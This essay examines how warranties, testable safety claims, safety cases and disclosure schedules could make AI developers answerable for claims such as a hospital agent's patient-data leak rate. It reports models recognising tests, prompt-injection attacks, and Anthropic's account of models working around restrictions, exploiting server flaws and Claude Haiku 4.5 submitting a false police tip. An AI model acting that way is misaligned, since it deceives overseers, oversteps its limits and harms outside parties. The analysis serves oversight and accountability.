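**Sellers may not know their own quality.** This may be the most serious problem for AI, since models can behave differently when they recognise a test. A developer may sincerely believe a false claim. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent leaks at 1 in 2,000, and otherwise expects the promised rate to hold. Even if the hospital group were certain to prove a breach, the warranty would have an expected cost of about $820,000, so the developer would give it for $1.5 million. It would do so as long as it put the chance of being wrong below about 37%, or below about 75% if the group could prove a breach only half the time.

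So a warranty shows only roughly what the developer believes, and an overconfident developer will offer the same warranty as one that is right. The warranty still compensates the hospital group, and it gives the developer a financial reason to measure leaks properly before promising anything.

**Buyers who do not read the terms.** In Grossman's model, buyers notice everything a seller leaves out. But a buyer who sees only the headline "$1 million warranty" will pay extra for it regardless of the exclusions, so the seller can collect m while writing terms that make L very small.

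### Whether warranties track quality

Kirmani and Rao's *No Pain, No Gain* reviews the evidence on how firms signal quality that buyers cannot observe. A firm pays for advertising whether or not its claims are true, but a warranty costs it much more if they are false. In theory, a warranty therefore tells buyers something about quality, but not all studies of consumer goods support this.

Joshua Wiener's *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?* (1985) found that appliances and motor vehicles with better warranties were more reliable. George Priest examined 62 warranties in *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1981) and favored a different explanation, that manufacturers cover the losses they can prevent or insure more cheaply than customers can, and exclude the rest. The two explanations could both be right, since a maker of reliable goods can also cover defects more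 cheaply. Priest's explanation fits the copyright indemnities in AI contracts, which exclude risks the customer controls.

### Warranties on security software

Security software is a closer comparison to AI than a washing machine is. Buyers can't observe how well it works, attackers adapt to it, and the buyers' own systems affect the result. In 2014, WhiteHat Security promised that if a customer was hacked, it would refund the customer's fees and pay the first $250,000 of the costs. Woods counts thirteen more warranties like this by 2023, with limits of up to $5 million.

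The best evidence that warranties signal quality is Woods' comparison of 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect laptops, servers and other devices. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of 5, and the others averaged 4.46. The difference is statistically significant, but the large number of ratings makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because only five vendors offered warranties and they may differ from the rest in many ways. Ratings also reflect things like customer service, and Woods acknowledges that customers find it hard to judge how many attacks a product stops, even after installing it.

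The terms are much less impressive than the limits. Woods and Moore examined 15 warranties on security products and found that ten promised only to repair or replace a defective product. The other five covered the consequences of an attack, but one of those paid only for ransoms. None covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties, which could be a large part of what a leak costs a hospital.

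One of the five came from AsTech, which tested customers' web applications for flaws. Its chief executive told eWeek that the warranty did not cover phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over access. AsTech also excluded some attacks on the applications themselves, and other vendors had exclusions of their own:

| Product | Highest payment | Notable exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AsTech's review of source code | $5 million | Attacks through flaws that were not publicly known |
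| Back-up service | $50,000 | Breaches due to weak or stolen passwords |
| Network monitoring | $1 million or twice the licence fee | Anything other than a sustained, targeted attack by a skilled group |
| Rubrik's back-up warranty | $5 million | Ransoms demanded under threat of publishing the data |

Some of these exclusions are reasonable, because a back-up can restore locked data but cannot stop a thief from publishing it. The monitoring company's exclusion is harder to defend, since ordinary attacks are more common and, as Woods and Moore observe, presumably easier to detect.

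Rapid7's *Limited Breach Protection Warranty Agreement* (2026) shows how restrictive a warranty's conditions can be. A customer with more than 10,000 protected devices can recover at most $1 million over its whole subscription term for investigators, legal advice, public relations and help for the people affected. Rapid7 must approve the supplier and the spending in advance. The customer must keep its devices in the required configuration at all times and report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The warranty does not apply if the attacker came in through a part of the customer's network that Rapid7 was not protecting.

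Two further clauses undermine the economic argument. Rapid7 owes nothing if its own insurer refuses the claim, and it can end the warranty immediately, for any reason, with no further liability. An arbitrator might not let Rapid7 cancel to escape a valid claim. But if it could cancel that way, the warranty would cost a bad vendor no more than a good one, and buyers could infer nothing from it.

Vendors appear to have paid out very little on their warranties. Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike, a large security company, had paid no claims in the first four years of its warranty, according to its chief executive. CrowdStrike's annual report of March 2026, in *Commitments and Contingencies*, records no material costs from its warranties and indemnities, and SentinelOne's *Commitments and Contingencies* contains a similar statement. Both companies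 may still have made payments too small to be material, and both have insurance that may cover such payments.

Low payouts could mean that the products stop nearly all covered attacks, that the terms exclude most of the attacks that succeed, or that customers don't bother to claim. Neither annual report gives the number of claims that customers made or the company refused. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete Warranty* (2021) sends disputes to arbitration, so any refusals are unlikely to become public.

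CrowdStrike's breach warranty covers certain costs of a cybersecurity breach, so it did not apply to the company's most expensive failure, a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike has since recorded about $178 million in related expenses, after insurance. Delta Air Lines sued for breach of contract and gross negligence, among other things, and part of its case survived CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss. An AI developer could likewise warrant against leaks and then cause a much larger loss in some other way.

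Cyber warranties also tend not to last. Coalition found that four of the six announced before 2020 had seemingly disappeared. It says that insurance regulators have received reports from customers who didn't get what they thought they were buying, as one would expect if buyers don't read the terms. Coalition sells cyber insurance, which gives it an interest in criticising warranties, and Woods worked there when he wrote his 2023 paper. That paper is nevertheless fairly favourable to warranties and suggests that governments could encourage them. It also found no security warranty on any software outside the security industry.

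Woods and Moore conclude that these warranties transfer too little risk to fix the market but are more than a marketing trick. They are useful mainly because they stop vendors from exaggerating. A vendor that promises to pay for failures has to specify which failures it covers, and a careful reader can learn from the exclusions what the product doesn't do.

The same would apply to the hospital group. Suppose a developer warrants the leak rate but excludes leaks caused by prompt injection, and those attacks cause 600 of the 1,000 leaks. Only the other 400 then count, which is 200 above the promised number, so the developer owes $1 million. That is less than the $1.5 million it earned from the claim, so the warranty would not deter a lie even if the hospital group were certain to prove the breach. But the hospital group would learn from the exclusion, before it signed, which attacks the developer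 was unwilling to cover.

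## Wording a safety claim so that it can be proved false

The claim "Our model is safe for hospital use" is hard to prove false. After a leak, the developer could say that "safe" never meant perfect, or that the hospital group set the agent up badly. To recover money, the group needs a claim that specific evidence would contradict.

Courts also decline to enforce puffery, which is sales talk so vague that no reasonable buyer would treat it as a promise. In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company, an English case of 1893, the Court of Appeal rejected the company's argument that its advertisement for a device against influenza was puffery. The company had promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the device three times a day for two weeks as directed, and had announced that £1,000 was in the bank to show it was sincere. A slogan about good health would probably not have bound the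 company. "Safe for hospital use" falls somewhere between the two, and the parties might have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether it is binding.

A testable warranty specifies seven things: the system and version, the event that counts, how many events are too many, the conditions of use, the counting method, the period, and who decides disputes. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expected AI developers who argue that a system would not cause a catastrophe to specify the system, its setting, the length of time and an acceptable probability, such as 0.1%. A warranty also needs an agreed way of counting and someone to decide disputes, because money depends on the answer.

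### Rewriting the hospital claim

The wording in this example is invented, like the hospital group itself.

"Our model" could mean a single model or the whole service, including its filters and any older fallback model that takes over some requests. The hospital group wants the claim to cover the whole service, so it proposes: "The agent service, in every version supplied to the hospital group, is safe for hospital use." With this wording, the developer can't blame a leak on a fallback model. But the developer is also promising that versions it hasn't built yet will be safe, so it will probably want a higher price or the right to renegotiate after a major update.

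The parties must next replace "safe" with "does not send patient data to an unauthorised recipient". This makes clear what would count as a breach, but it gives the hospital group much less protection. It would not be a breach if the agent deleted records or booked the wrong operation, so the group needs separate promises about those events or has to bear the risk itself.

The new words need definitions too. If "unauthorised recipient" means anyone outside a list that the hospital group maintains, a computer can check each message. If it means anyone without a legitimate need for the data, a person has to judge each case, but the warranty also covers a record sent to a doctor on the list who isn't treating that patient. The parties must also decide whether a session that sends out ten records counts once or ten times. In this example it counts once.

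A promise of no leaks would almost certainly be false within days, so the warranty must include a maximum rate, "in at most 1 session in 10,000". The developer can then sign it honestly, and the hospital group accepts about 200 leaks a year without compensation.

That number could still describe either the agent's underlying tendency to leak or the leaks that actually happen. Suppose the agent leaks 210 times in 2 million sessions. A developer that had promised a tendency could reply that an agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would leak at least that often in about a quarter of years. The hospital group would need about 225 leaks before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. Promising a maximum count avoids this argument, although an honest developer will sometimes have to pay for bad luck.

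The developer will also want conditions of use, such as "while the data filter is on and the agent is handling scheduling or correspondence". These exclude uses that nobody tested, but they also give the developer excuses. If a technician switched the filter off for one afternoon in March, the developer might refuse to pay for leaks in October. The hospital group should therefore agree to exclude only leaks caused by its own failure to follow the conditions.

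Adding "as counted from the outgoing-message log" settles how to count leaks but excludes any that the log doesn't record, such as patient details pasted into a shared calendar. Checking every session may also be too expensive. Suppose an auditor checks a random 100,000 of the year's 2 million sessions and finds 50 leaks. The best estimate for the year is 1,000 leaks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 740 to 1,320. At $5,000 for each leak above 200, the developer would owe between $2.7 million and $5.6 million, so the contract should state that the parties will use the best estimate.

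The length of the period matters because an annual total can conceal a short burst of failures. If the agent leaked 150 times in the week after an update and 50 times in the rest of the year, the developer would owe nothing under the annual limit. With a limit of 50 per quarter, the developer would pay for at least 100 of those leaks. But chance affects small counts more, so with quarterly limits a developer whose true rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 would expect to pay about $56,000 a year, twice as much as with an annual limit.

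Finally, someone has to decide whether the developer kept its promise. Venture investors face the same problem when they release money in stages as a start-up reaches agreed milestones. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) reports that disputes rise as these arrangements spread, and advises the parties to use "objective, auditable criteria" and agree on who decides. The hospital group and the developer could name an independent auditor with access to both sides' logs. This would be faster than arbitration but would leave each side little chance to challenge a bad decision.

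If the parties choose an annual limit, the result might be:

> In each contract year, the agent service, in every version supplied, will send patient data to recipients outside the approved list in no more than 1 in 10,000 sessions. The named auditor will count these sessions from the outgoing-message log. A session does not count if the hospital group caused the disclosure by departing from the agreed settings. The developer will pay $5,000 for each session above the limit.

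Fixing the payment at $5,000 avoids a later argument about which costs are indirect, though courts may refuse to enforce a fixed sum far above any plausible loss. With this wording, the hospital group could prove a breach using a log and simple arithmetic.

### "In all material respects"

OpenAI's documentation warranty applies only "in all material respects", so minor departures from the documentation don't breach it. That is sensible for a manual with hundreds of statements, where one mislabelled menu shouldn't put the seller in breach.

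The phrase "in all material respects" does more harm in a warranty with a numerical threshold. A developer that promised at most 1 leak in 10,000 sessions, and whose agent leaked in 1 in 8,000, could argue that it had kept its promise in all material respects. The difference is 50 leaks a year, or $250,000. The parties already decided how many leaks to tolerate when they chose the threshold, and the phrase lets the developer claim a further allowance.

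Buyers of companies often deal with this by adding a "materiality scrape", a clause that tells the parties to ignore words like "material" when deciding whether the seller breached a warranty, how much it owes, or both. According to Goulston & Storrs' *2025 ABA Private Target M&A Deal Points Study*, the share of deals with a scrape rose from 14% in the 2005 edition to 87% in the 2025 edition. An AI customer could ask for the same clause or leave the phrase out of any warranty that contains a number.

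### How many clean sessions a claim needs

Before promising a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions, a developer needs to know whether it is true. Suppose the agent leaks in each session with probability p, independently of other sessions. The chance of no leaks in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. So if n sessions produce no leaks, the developer can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 3/n.

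Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the rule requires about 30,000 clean sessions. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, 30,000 clean sessions would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

The trial would very likely detect the leakier agent in the example. At a true rate of 1 in 2,000, that agent would leak about 15 times on average during the trial, and the chance of seeing no leaks is about 1 in 3 million.

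It is much less kind to good agents. An agent that leaks in 1 session in 20,000 is twice as good as promised, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 sessions without a leak. A larger trial can allow some failures and still support the same claim:

| Leaks found | Sessions needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
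| 10 | 170,000 |

The agent that leaks in 1 session in 20,000 would pass the largest of these trials about 76% of the time. The parties should choose the size of the trial before it starts, because a developer that kept adding sessions until it had a passing result would pass more often than the 95% figure implies.

This assumes that the developer notices every leak. If its checks catch only half of them, 30,000 apparently clean sessions support a claimed leak rate of about 1 in 5,000.

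### Why clean trials can mislead

**Repeated trials may not be independent.** A developer could produce 30,000 sessions by running 300 scripts 100 times each. If the agent nearly always handles a given script the same way, the test is closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and 300 trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 1%.

**Real use differs from the test.** Hospital staff will make requests that no tester thought of. Clymer and colleagues distinguish between conditions of use that may differ from those of the test and rare inputs that cause serious misbehaviour but may never turn up in the sample. More trials of the same kind help to find rare inputs, but they don't help if the test conditions differ from the hospital's. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that some unexpected behaviours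 emerge only when people test a system under deployment-like conditions.

**The model may recognise the test.** Test awareness appeared to affect Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts. If the hospital agent recognised the same share of its trials and never leaked in them, only 17,100 of the 30,000 clean sessions would provide evidence about real use, enough to support a claim of about 1 in 5,700. If it recognised every trial, the test would provide no such evidence.

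The 3/n rule assumes that leaks have a fixed probability, but attackers look for the sessions that fail and can raise that probability by trying harder. Suppose 2,000 of the hospital group's 2 million sessions contain a prompt injection, and every successful attack causes a leak. At the lowest success rate Gray Swan measured for Fable 5.1 (0.1%), the agent would leak about twice a year. At the rates for the stronger attacker, it would leak about 256 times a year with the extra filters (12.80%) and 1,137 times without them (56.87%). These rates come from different tasks and aren't a forecast for hospitals, but they show that whether the developer keeps its promise could depend only on who attacks.

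**Updates make old results out of date.** The hospital group could easily use six configurations in five months, and fresh trials of each would take 180,000 sessions. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build applications on another company's model, which may change outside their control. A start-up that sells a hospital agent built on Anthropic's or OpenAI's model might therefore be promising the behaviour of a model it can't freeze or inspect. It would need advance notice of updates, and ideally a matching warranty from the model's developer.

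A warranty that counts leaks in use puts all these risks on the developer, whereas a warranty of the test results leaves them with the hospital group. Counting leaks in use also produces evidence quickly. The group runs 30,000 sessions in about five and a half days, so if someone was checking for leaks, they would probably notice a leak rate of 1 in 2,000 in the agent's first week.

### Which claims a developer can warrant

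A safety case explains why anyone should believe a claim despite these problems. Companies in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, many of which are structured as claims, arguments and evidence. In the hospital example, the claim is a leak rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and the evidence is 30,000 trials without a leak. The weakest part is the argument that the trials resemble real sessions closely enough for the result to apply to them.

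Clymer and colleagues group arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause the harm, that outside controls would stop it, that it behaves well even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The hospital developer would probably combine the second and third, citing a data filter as the outside control and the agent's record as evidence that it behaves well.

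A warranty entitles the customer to compensation if the developer's claim is false. A safety case is only an argument that the claim is true, so a developer can write an excellent one, turn out to be wrong and owe nothing. But a safety case is useful when drafting warranties, because it breaks a big claim into smaller ones that a developer may be willing to promise separately.

Lee and colleagues sort the claims in AI safety cases into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based claims, and note that these categories can overlap. Going by the ordinary meaning of the labels, a leak rate is an assertion about the system, a rule that records go only to approved recipients is a constraint, and "the model cannot help design a novel weapon" is a claim about capability. Constraints are generally the easiest to warrant and capability claims the hardest. The five kinds of safety claim differ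 in a similar way:

| Kind of claim | How a developer could warrant it | Invented wording |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | As fact | "Version 7 leaked in none of the 30,000 sessions of the November trial." |
| Absence of a capability | Hardly at all; only the testing behind it | "After extra training on the tasks, the model completed none of the 40 set tasks." |
| Rate in use | As fact, if someone can count the events | "The service will leak in no more than 1 session per 10,000." |
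| Safeguard in place | As fact at signing, then as process | "A filter checks every outgoing message, and the developer will keep it running." |
| Future conduct | As process | "The developer will repeat the trial before each update." |

The absence of a capability is the hardest claim to warrant because it covers everything anyone might get the model to do. Even many failed attempts to elicit the capability cannot prove the claim, though one success would disprove it. In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues outline for such a claim, testers identify ways to cause harm and design simpler tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do. They then train the model on those tasks and find that it still fails. A developer could warrant that these tests took place and that the model failed them. But the argument also depends on the testers being about as good as real attackers at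 finding dangerous strategies, a judgement that no developer could sensibly guarantee.

It is also unclear what a customer would claim for, because if a model helped someone build a weapon, most of the victims would have no contract with the developer.

A developer can comply with a process warranty by running every test it promised and keeping the filter on all year, and still leak 1,000 records. Process warranties are useful mainly where nobody can count the harmful events, or where the harm would be so great that compensation afterwards would do little good.

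Lee and colleagues observe that developers often argue by comparison, for instance by claiming that an AI system is no worse than what people used before. A hospital group might like such a promise, because it cares more about whether the agent leaks records less often than its own staff than about whether it meets a round number. But the group would have to know how often its staff misdirect records, and it may never have counted.

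### Promises that a machine can check

Some claims about software can be proved without trials. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. A computer checks each proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

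The proofs cover 239 test programs that feed arbitrary input into the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they address whether a program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Ordinary testing would find no crash in many inputs, which leaves the 3/n problem, but a proof covers every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs still depend on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and apply only to the specified programs. A seller could nevertheless warrant the proven result as fact with very little risk, and a buyer could run the proof checker before signing.

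Leaking patient data is much harder to define than crashing. A mathematical definition of a leak would have to cover a diagnosis that the agent paraphrased in an otherwise harmless email.

The developer may instead be able to prove that the agent's actions follow agreed rules. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which an AI agent must supply, with every action, a proof that the action follows the rules. A separate program, called the Airlock, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The paper proves that the rules hold whatever the agent tries, given certain assumptions about the surrounding system.

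In the main example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a trip for a family. The agent may commit at most €2,000 and may send a passport only to the designated consulate. It then reads a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and tries to comply. The Airlock blocks the attempt because the address is not approved, without needing to detect the attack or determine why the agent tried to send the passport.

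A hospital version could allow patient files to go only to recipients on an approved list. For any route that the Airlock controlled, the developer could then promise zero leaks instead of 1 in 10,000, even if an attacker had taken over the agent. The agent could still send a record to the wrong person on the list. It could also leak information in an ordinary message. In the travel example the agent never sees the passport's contents, but a hospital agent often has to read a record to do its job, and it could repeat what it read unless the rules covered every message it could send.

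The parties would also still have to trust the Airlock's software, the proof checker and the descriptions of what each tool does. Ciliberto and colleagues want the contract to record who answers for each of these assumptions, which comes close to a list of warranties. The developer could warrant that the email tool sends messages only to the address it is given, and the hospital group could warrant that its list of approved recipients is correct. Both promises are far easier to check than a promise about how a language model behaves.

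Some rules require a judgement, such as whether a hotel is suitable for a family. For these, the parties choose an AI model and a prompt when they sign, and treat the model's recorded answer as the truth. The hospital group could use the same method to decide cheaply whether each message contained patient data, but both sides would be bound by the model's mistakes.

### What investors and acquirers ask for

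People who buy or invest in AI companies already negotiate warranties about AI, but most of these warranties concern something other than how models behave. Their contracts are still a good place to look for promises about model behavior, because buyers and investors have money at stake and lawyers to draft for them.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US trade body, publishes widely used model contracts. The October 2024 version of its *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* includes an optional warranty on generative AI. The company promises that it uses AI tools in line with their licences and the law, that it keeps confidential information out of tools that would train on it, and that it has not used AI in ways it believes would materially weaken its ownership of important intellectual property. A company could make all these promises truthfully while selling an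 agent that leaked patient records every day. NVCA (2025) highlighted national security rules, data rules and staged investment when it announced the next revision.

A drafting note in the 2024 agreement helps explain the narrow scope. Venture investors use warranties mainly to get information, and they don't expect to sue a company over an honest mistake. Acquirers do use warranties to shift risk, so they might ask for more.

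Wachtell Lipton's *Intellectual Property Issues in M&A Transactions* (2025) lists seven warranties that an acquirer might request. Two concern patents and copyright in work made with AI, a third requires the seller to identify where it uses AI, and a fourth covers infringement by training data and outputs. The other three are closer to safety: reasonable measures against bias, reasonable measures against the disclosure of confidential data through AI, and a statement that the company's use of AI has not led to adverse consequences, claims or investigations.

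The warranty on disclosure addresses the hospital group's exact problem, but the seller promises only to follow a process. A seller that had taken reasonable measures would not be in breach even after 1,000 leaks. In the statement about adverse consequences, the seller promises that a fact is true, but only about the past. The guide's emphasis on ownership is unsurprising, since it comes from a chapter on AI in a book about intellectual property.

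Other law firms' lists go a little further. Mayer Brown's *Key Representations and Warranties in Tech M&A* (2025) includes statements that the company's model has not produced discriminatory or unlawful outputs and that the company has not marketed any AI capability in a false or misleading way. If someone bought an AI developer on those terms, the second statement could make the seller liable for misleading safety claims in the developer's advertising and perhaps in its system cards. But any compensation would go to the buyer of the company rather than to the hospital that had relied on the claim.

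*Acquiring AI* (2025), by the Canadian law firm Torys, tells the parties to consider whether a seller "can or should" give assurances about a model's accuracy, reliability, robustness and security. It also suggests a promise that the model will work as its documentation describes, with its limits clearly recorded, and asks about past cases in which the AI harmed people. It does not propose a threshold or method of measurement.

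The strongest promises about behaviour come from Britain. Orrick's *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026) compares the NVCA contract with the British Venture Capital Association's, which Orrick's lawyers helped to revise. According to Orrick, a company using the British contract warrants that its AI systems don't produce inaccurate or biased results, pose a risk or cause harm.

These promises are broad enough to cover a leak, but they have the same fault as "safe for hospital use". Every language model sometimes produces an inaccurate result, so the promises, read literally, would put almost any AI company in breach on the day it signed. A careful founder would list exceptions or negotiate softer wording, and Orrick notes that the British form contains many optional phrases in brackets. Specifying an error rate, a test and a period would give the investor a narrower promise that the founder could keep.

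Orrick concedes that AI warranties partly repackage older promises about privacy, security and intellectual property. Haynes Boone's *Addressing AI Risks in Merger and Acquisition Transactions* is more sceptical. When a company's main value is its own AI, the firm considers a generic warranty about AI use "frequently the wrong tool" and advises buyers to focus on who owns the models and where the training data came from.

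That advice makes sense for an acquirer. If it discovers a flaw in the model after closing, it can retrain the model or add a filter, but it may be unable to obtain a missing right to the training data at any reasonable price. The hospital group, by contrast, has little reason to care who owns the model and cannot repair it when it leaks.

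## Disclosure schedules and knowledge qualifiers

A developer that agrees to a precise warranty usually knows some facts that contradict it, and its logs may contain others that nobody has read. Lawyers list the known facts in a disclosure schedule and negotiate over knowledge qualifiers to deal with the unknown ones. These qualifiers are phrases such as "to the seller's knowledge" that limit a warranty to what named people knew or should have known.

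### Listing the known faults

A flat warranty is one without a knowledge qualifier. Suppose a hospital group asks a developer for a flat warranty that the developer's models have never submitted false information to an outside website. If the developer knows of a case and signs without disclosing it, it is in breach from the first day. It can avoid the breach only by listing the case in the disclosure schedule or refusing the warranty, and the hospital group learns something either way.

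Anthropic, for example, would have cases to list in a disclosure schedule. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

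One of the forms was for tips to the police. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on random web pages when the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The page gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, and then found it among the site's spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

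A schedule entry might read as follows. The wording is invented, but the facts come from these accounts:

> This exception to clause 7 (no false submissions) covers only the following event ...

The parties would probably argue most about the last sentence. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to what it calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. A developer would rather list that tendency than the single event, because the warranty would then exclude every later event with the same cause. That exclusion would cover an unknown number of future failures, whereas the seller of a company who lists a pending lawsuit excludes one known dispute.

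In the invented hospital example, suppose persistence causes 500 of the 1,000 leaks. If the developer lists persistence as an exception, only the other 500 leaks count. That is 300 above the promised number, so the developer owes $1.5 million instead of $4 million. The hospital group might accept the exception in return for a lower price, or for a rule that a person must approve every form the agent submits.

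### How specific an entry must be

English contracts usually require "fair" disclosure, meaning enough detail for the buyer to judge the nature and scope of the problem. A disclosure that "like all language models, the agent sometimes makes mistakes" would almost certainly fail that test. American contracts tend to rely on what the disclosure schedule lists, and often let an entry under one warranty qualify another only if its relevance to the other is reasonably apparent. A hospital group that wants the English standard should write it into the contract.

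Disclosing one problem doesn't cover similar ones. *Chancery Court Clarifies Delaware's Stance on Sandbagging and Transaction Multiple for Damages* (Favia, Dhanawade and Stanger, 2025) describes a dispute over the sale of Dura Medic, a medical equipment supplier. The sellers warranted that, apart from one notice they listed, no government authority had sent the company a written notice of alleged non-compliance in the previous three years. Soon after closing, the buyer found others, one of which led to a further government review and significant expense.

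The sellers replied that they had mentioned those notices on a conference call. The court found that they hadn't, and held that mentioning them on a call would have made no difference, because only the transaction documents could modify the warranty. By the same reasoning, the sample entry about the police tip would not cover the other case Anthropic disclosed, in which a model submitted forms to a different government website.

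### System cards compared with disclosure schedules

System cards already contain much of what a schedule would list. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, covers safety tests, the models' attempts to game their tasks, and a broad assessment of misalignment. But a card is not attached to a warranty, so a developer does not breach one by leaving something out.

The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that wrote to the police, has an acknowledged omission of this kind. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision "not to report full results" on a set of tests that tempt models into acts such as blackmail. The model had often said that it recognised the tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations. That is a sensible scientific reason, and Anthropic stated it publicly. But under a disclosure schedule, a developer that left out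 a result contradicting a warranty would be in breach, even if it had good reasons for the omission.

A card also goes out of date. Anthropic published this one about nine months before the false tip, so a customer who relied on it in August 2026 would have known nothing about the incident. The seller of a company, by contrast, has to make its disclosure schedule accurate on the day it gives the warranty.

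A schedule can include details that a public report leaves out, because schedules are usually confidential. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved in its October cases and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. A developer could include such details in a schedule, but would struggle to keep them secret if it had thousands of customers.

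### New facts after signing

SRS Acquiom's *2025 M&A Deal Terms Study* (2025), which covers more than 2,200 acquisitions of private companies, found that in 59% of the 2024 deals the parties signed first and closed later. A seller may discover a new problem before closing, so the contract should settle whether the seller can add it to the schedule and whether the buyer loses its claim by closing anyway. Buyers usually want the right to walk away, or to close and still claim, while sellers want the addition to cure the breach. Favia and colleagues advise sellers to negotiate a right to update, because a warning outside the documents probably won't protect them.

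A developer will keep finding new facts for as long as it supplies the service. If new entries in the schedule never limit its liability, it has less reason to report faults promptly, but if they always do, it can use them to cancel its warranty gradually. Suppose the developer lists persistence as an exception halfway through the year. The 250 leaks from this cause in the second half no longer count, so the payment falls from $4 million to $2.75 million. A reasonable compromise would be to allow the entry but let the hospital group leave with a refund of unused fees. The developer would still gain by finding faults early, and the group would not have to keep paying for a service with a narrower warranty.

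### When liability for hiding faults backfires

A higher penalty for hiding a fault can lead developers to disclose less, as Dye (2015) finds in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*. In Grossman's example of the box of apples, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, so they treat silence as bad news. In Dye's model, the seller has private information only some of the time, so a seller with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

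The seller learns an estimate of the asset's value with probability p, and either discloses it truthfully or says nothing. If the seller hides it, an investigator finds out with probability q. The seller then pays damages of β times the amount the buyer overpaid. Let P be the price if the seller discloses and N the price if it stays silent. In the version of the model where the seller keeps the original price, a seller who hides the estimate expects to end up with N − qβ(N − P). It does better by hiding if this is more than P, which means:

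(N − P)(1 − qβ) > 0

As long as qβ is less than 1, the seller hides the estimate whenever N is greater than P, meaning whenever it can get a higher price by staying silent. The expected damages take away only part of the gain, so the seller makes the same choice it would make with no penalty.

But the penalty does affect N. Buyers know they will receive damages if they discover a concealed fault, so they pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. That makes silence attractive to more sellers. Dye finds that, for a wide range of assumptions, sellers disclose less often as β rises.

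An invented example, simpler than Dye's model, shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $10 million a year to the hospital group, and half of all developers have test results that reveal its value. Without liability, the group would pay a silent developer about $4.1 million, so the 41% of tested developers with results below that would hide them. If the group catches half of those who hide a result and recovers its whole overpayment from them, it would pay a silent developer about $4.5 million, and 45% of tested developers would hide their results. Catching more of them has the same effect as raising damages, because only the product qβ matters here.

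The result reverses once qβ exceeds 1, and a seller with bad news then does better by disclosing it. With a 50% chance of discovery, damages would have to be more than double the overpayment, and courts rarely award that much for breach of contract. The effect is small in the example, and it depends on buyers pricing their future damages correctly, which real hospitals may not do. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that modest damages would get sellers to disclose hidden test results.

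The hospital group could instead ask for a warranty that the schedule lists every leak test the developer has run, with the results. A developer with a bad result would then have to list it, and could not claim to have nothing to report without breaking a promise that is easy to check against its records.

### Claiming for a fault the buyer knew about

A buyer is sandbagging if it claims for breach of a warranty that it knew was false when the deal closed. The hospital group would be sandbagging if it knew before signing that the warranted leak rate was false, then signed and claimed anyway. Older American law made such claims difficult because the buyer had to have relied on the warranty. *Sandbagging the Unsophisticated Seller* (Podolsky, 2024) cites a 1916 Delaware decision that required the buyer to allege reliance.

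New York's highest court took a different view in CBS v. Ziff-Davis in 1990. CBS had agreed to buy a group of magazines, but its accountants concluded before closing that the seller's financial statements overstated profits. The two sides closed anyway, agreeing that neither gave up its rights. The court let CBS claim for breach of warranty because CBS had believed it was buying the seller's promise about the profits, even though it doubted that the figures were true.

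A federal appeals court narrowed this rule two years later in Galli v. Metz. If the seller tells the buyer the truth before closing, the buyer loses its claim unless it expressly reserves its rights. If the buyer learns the truth from someone else, it may still recover.

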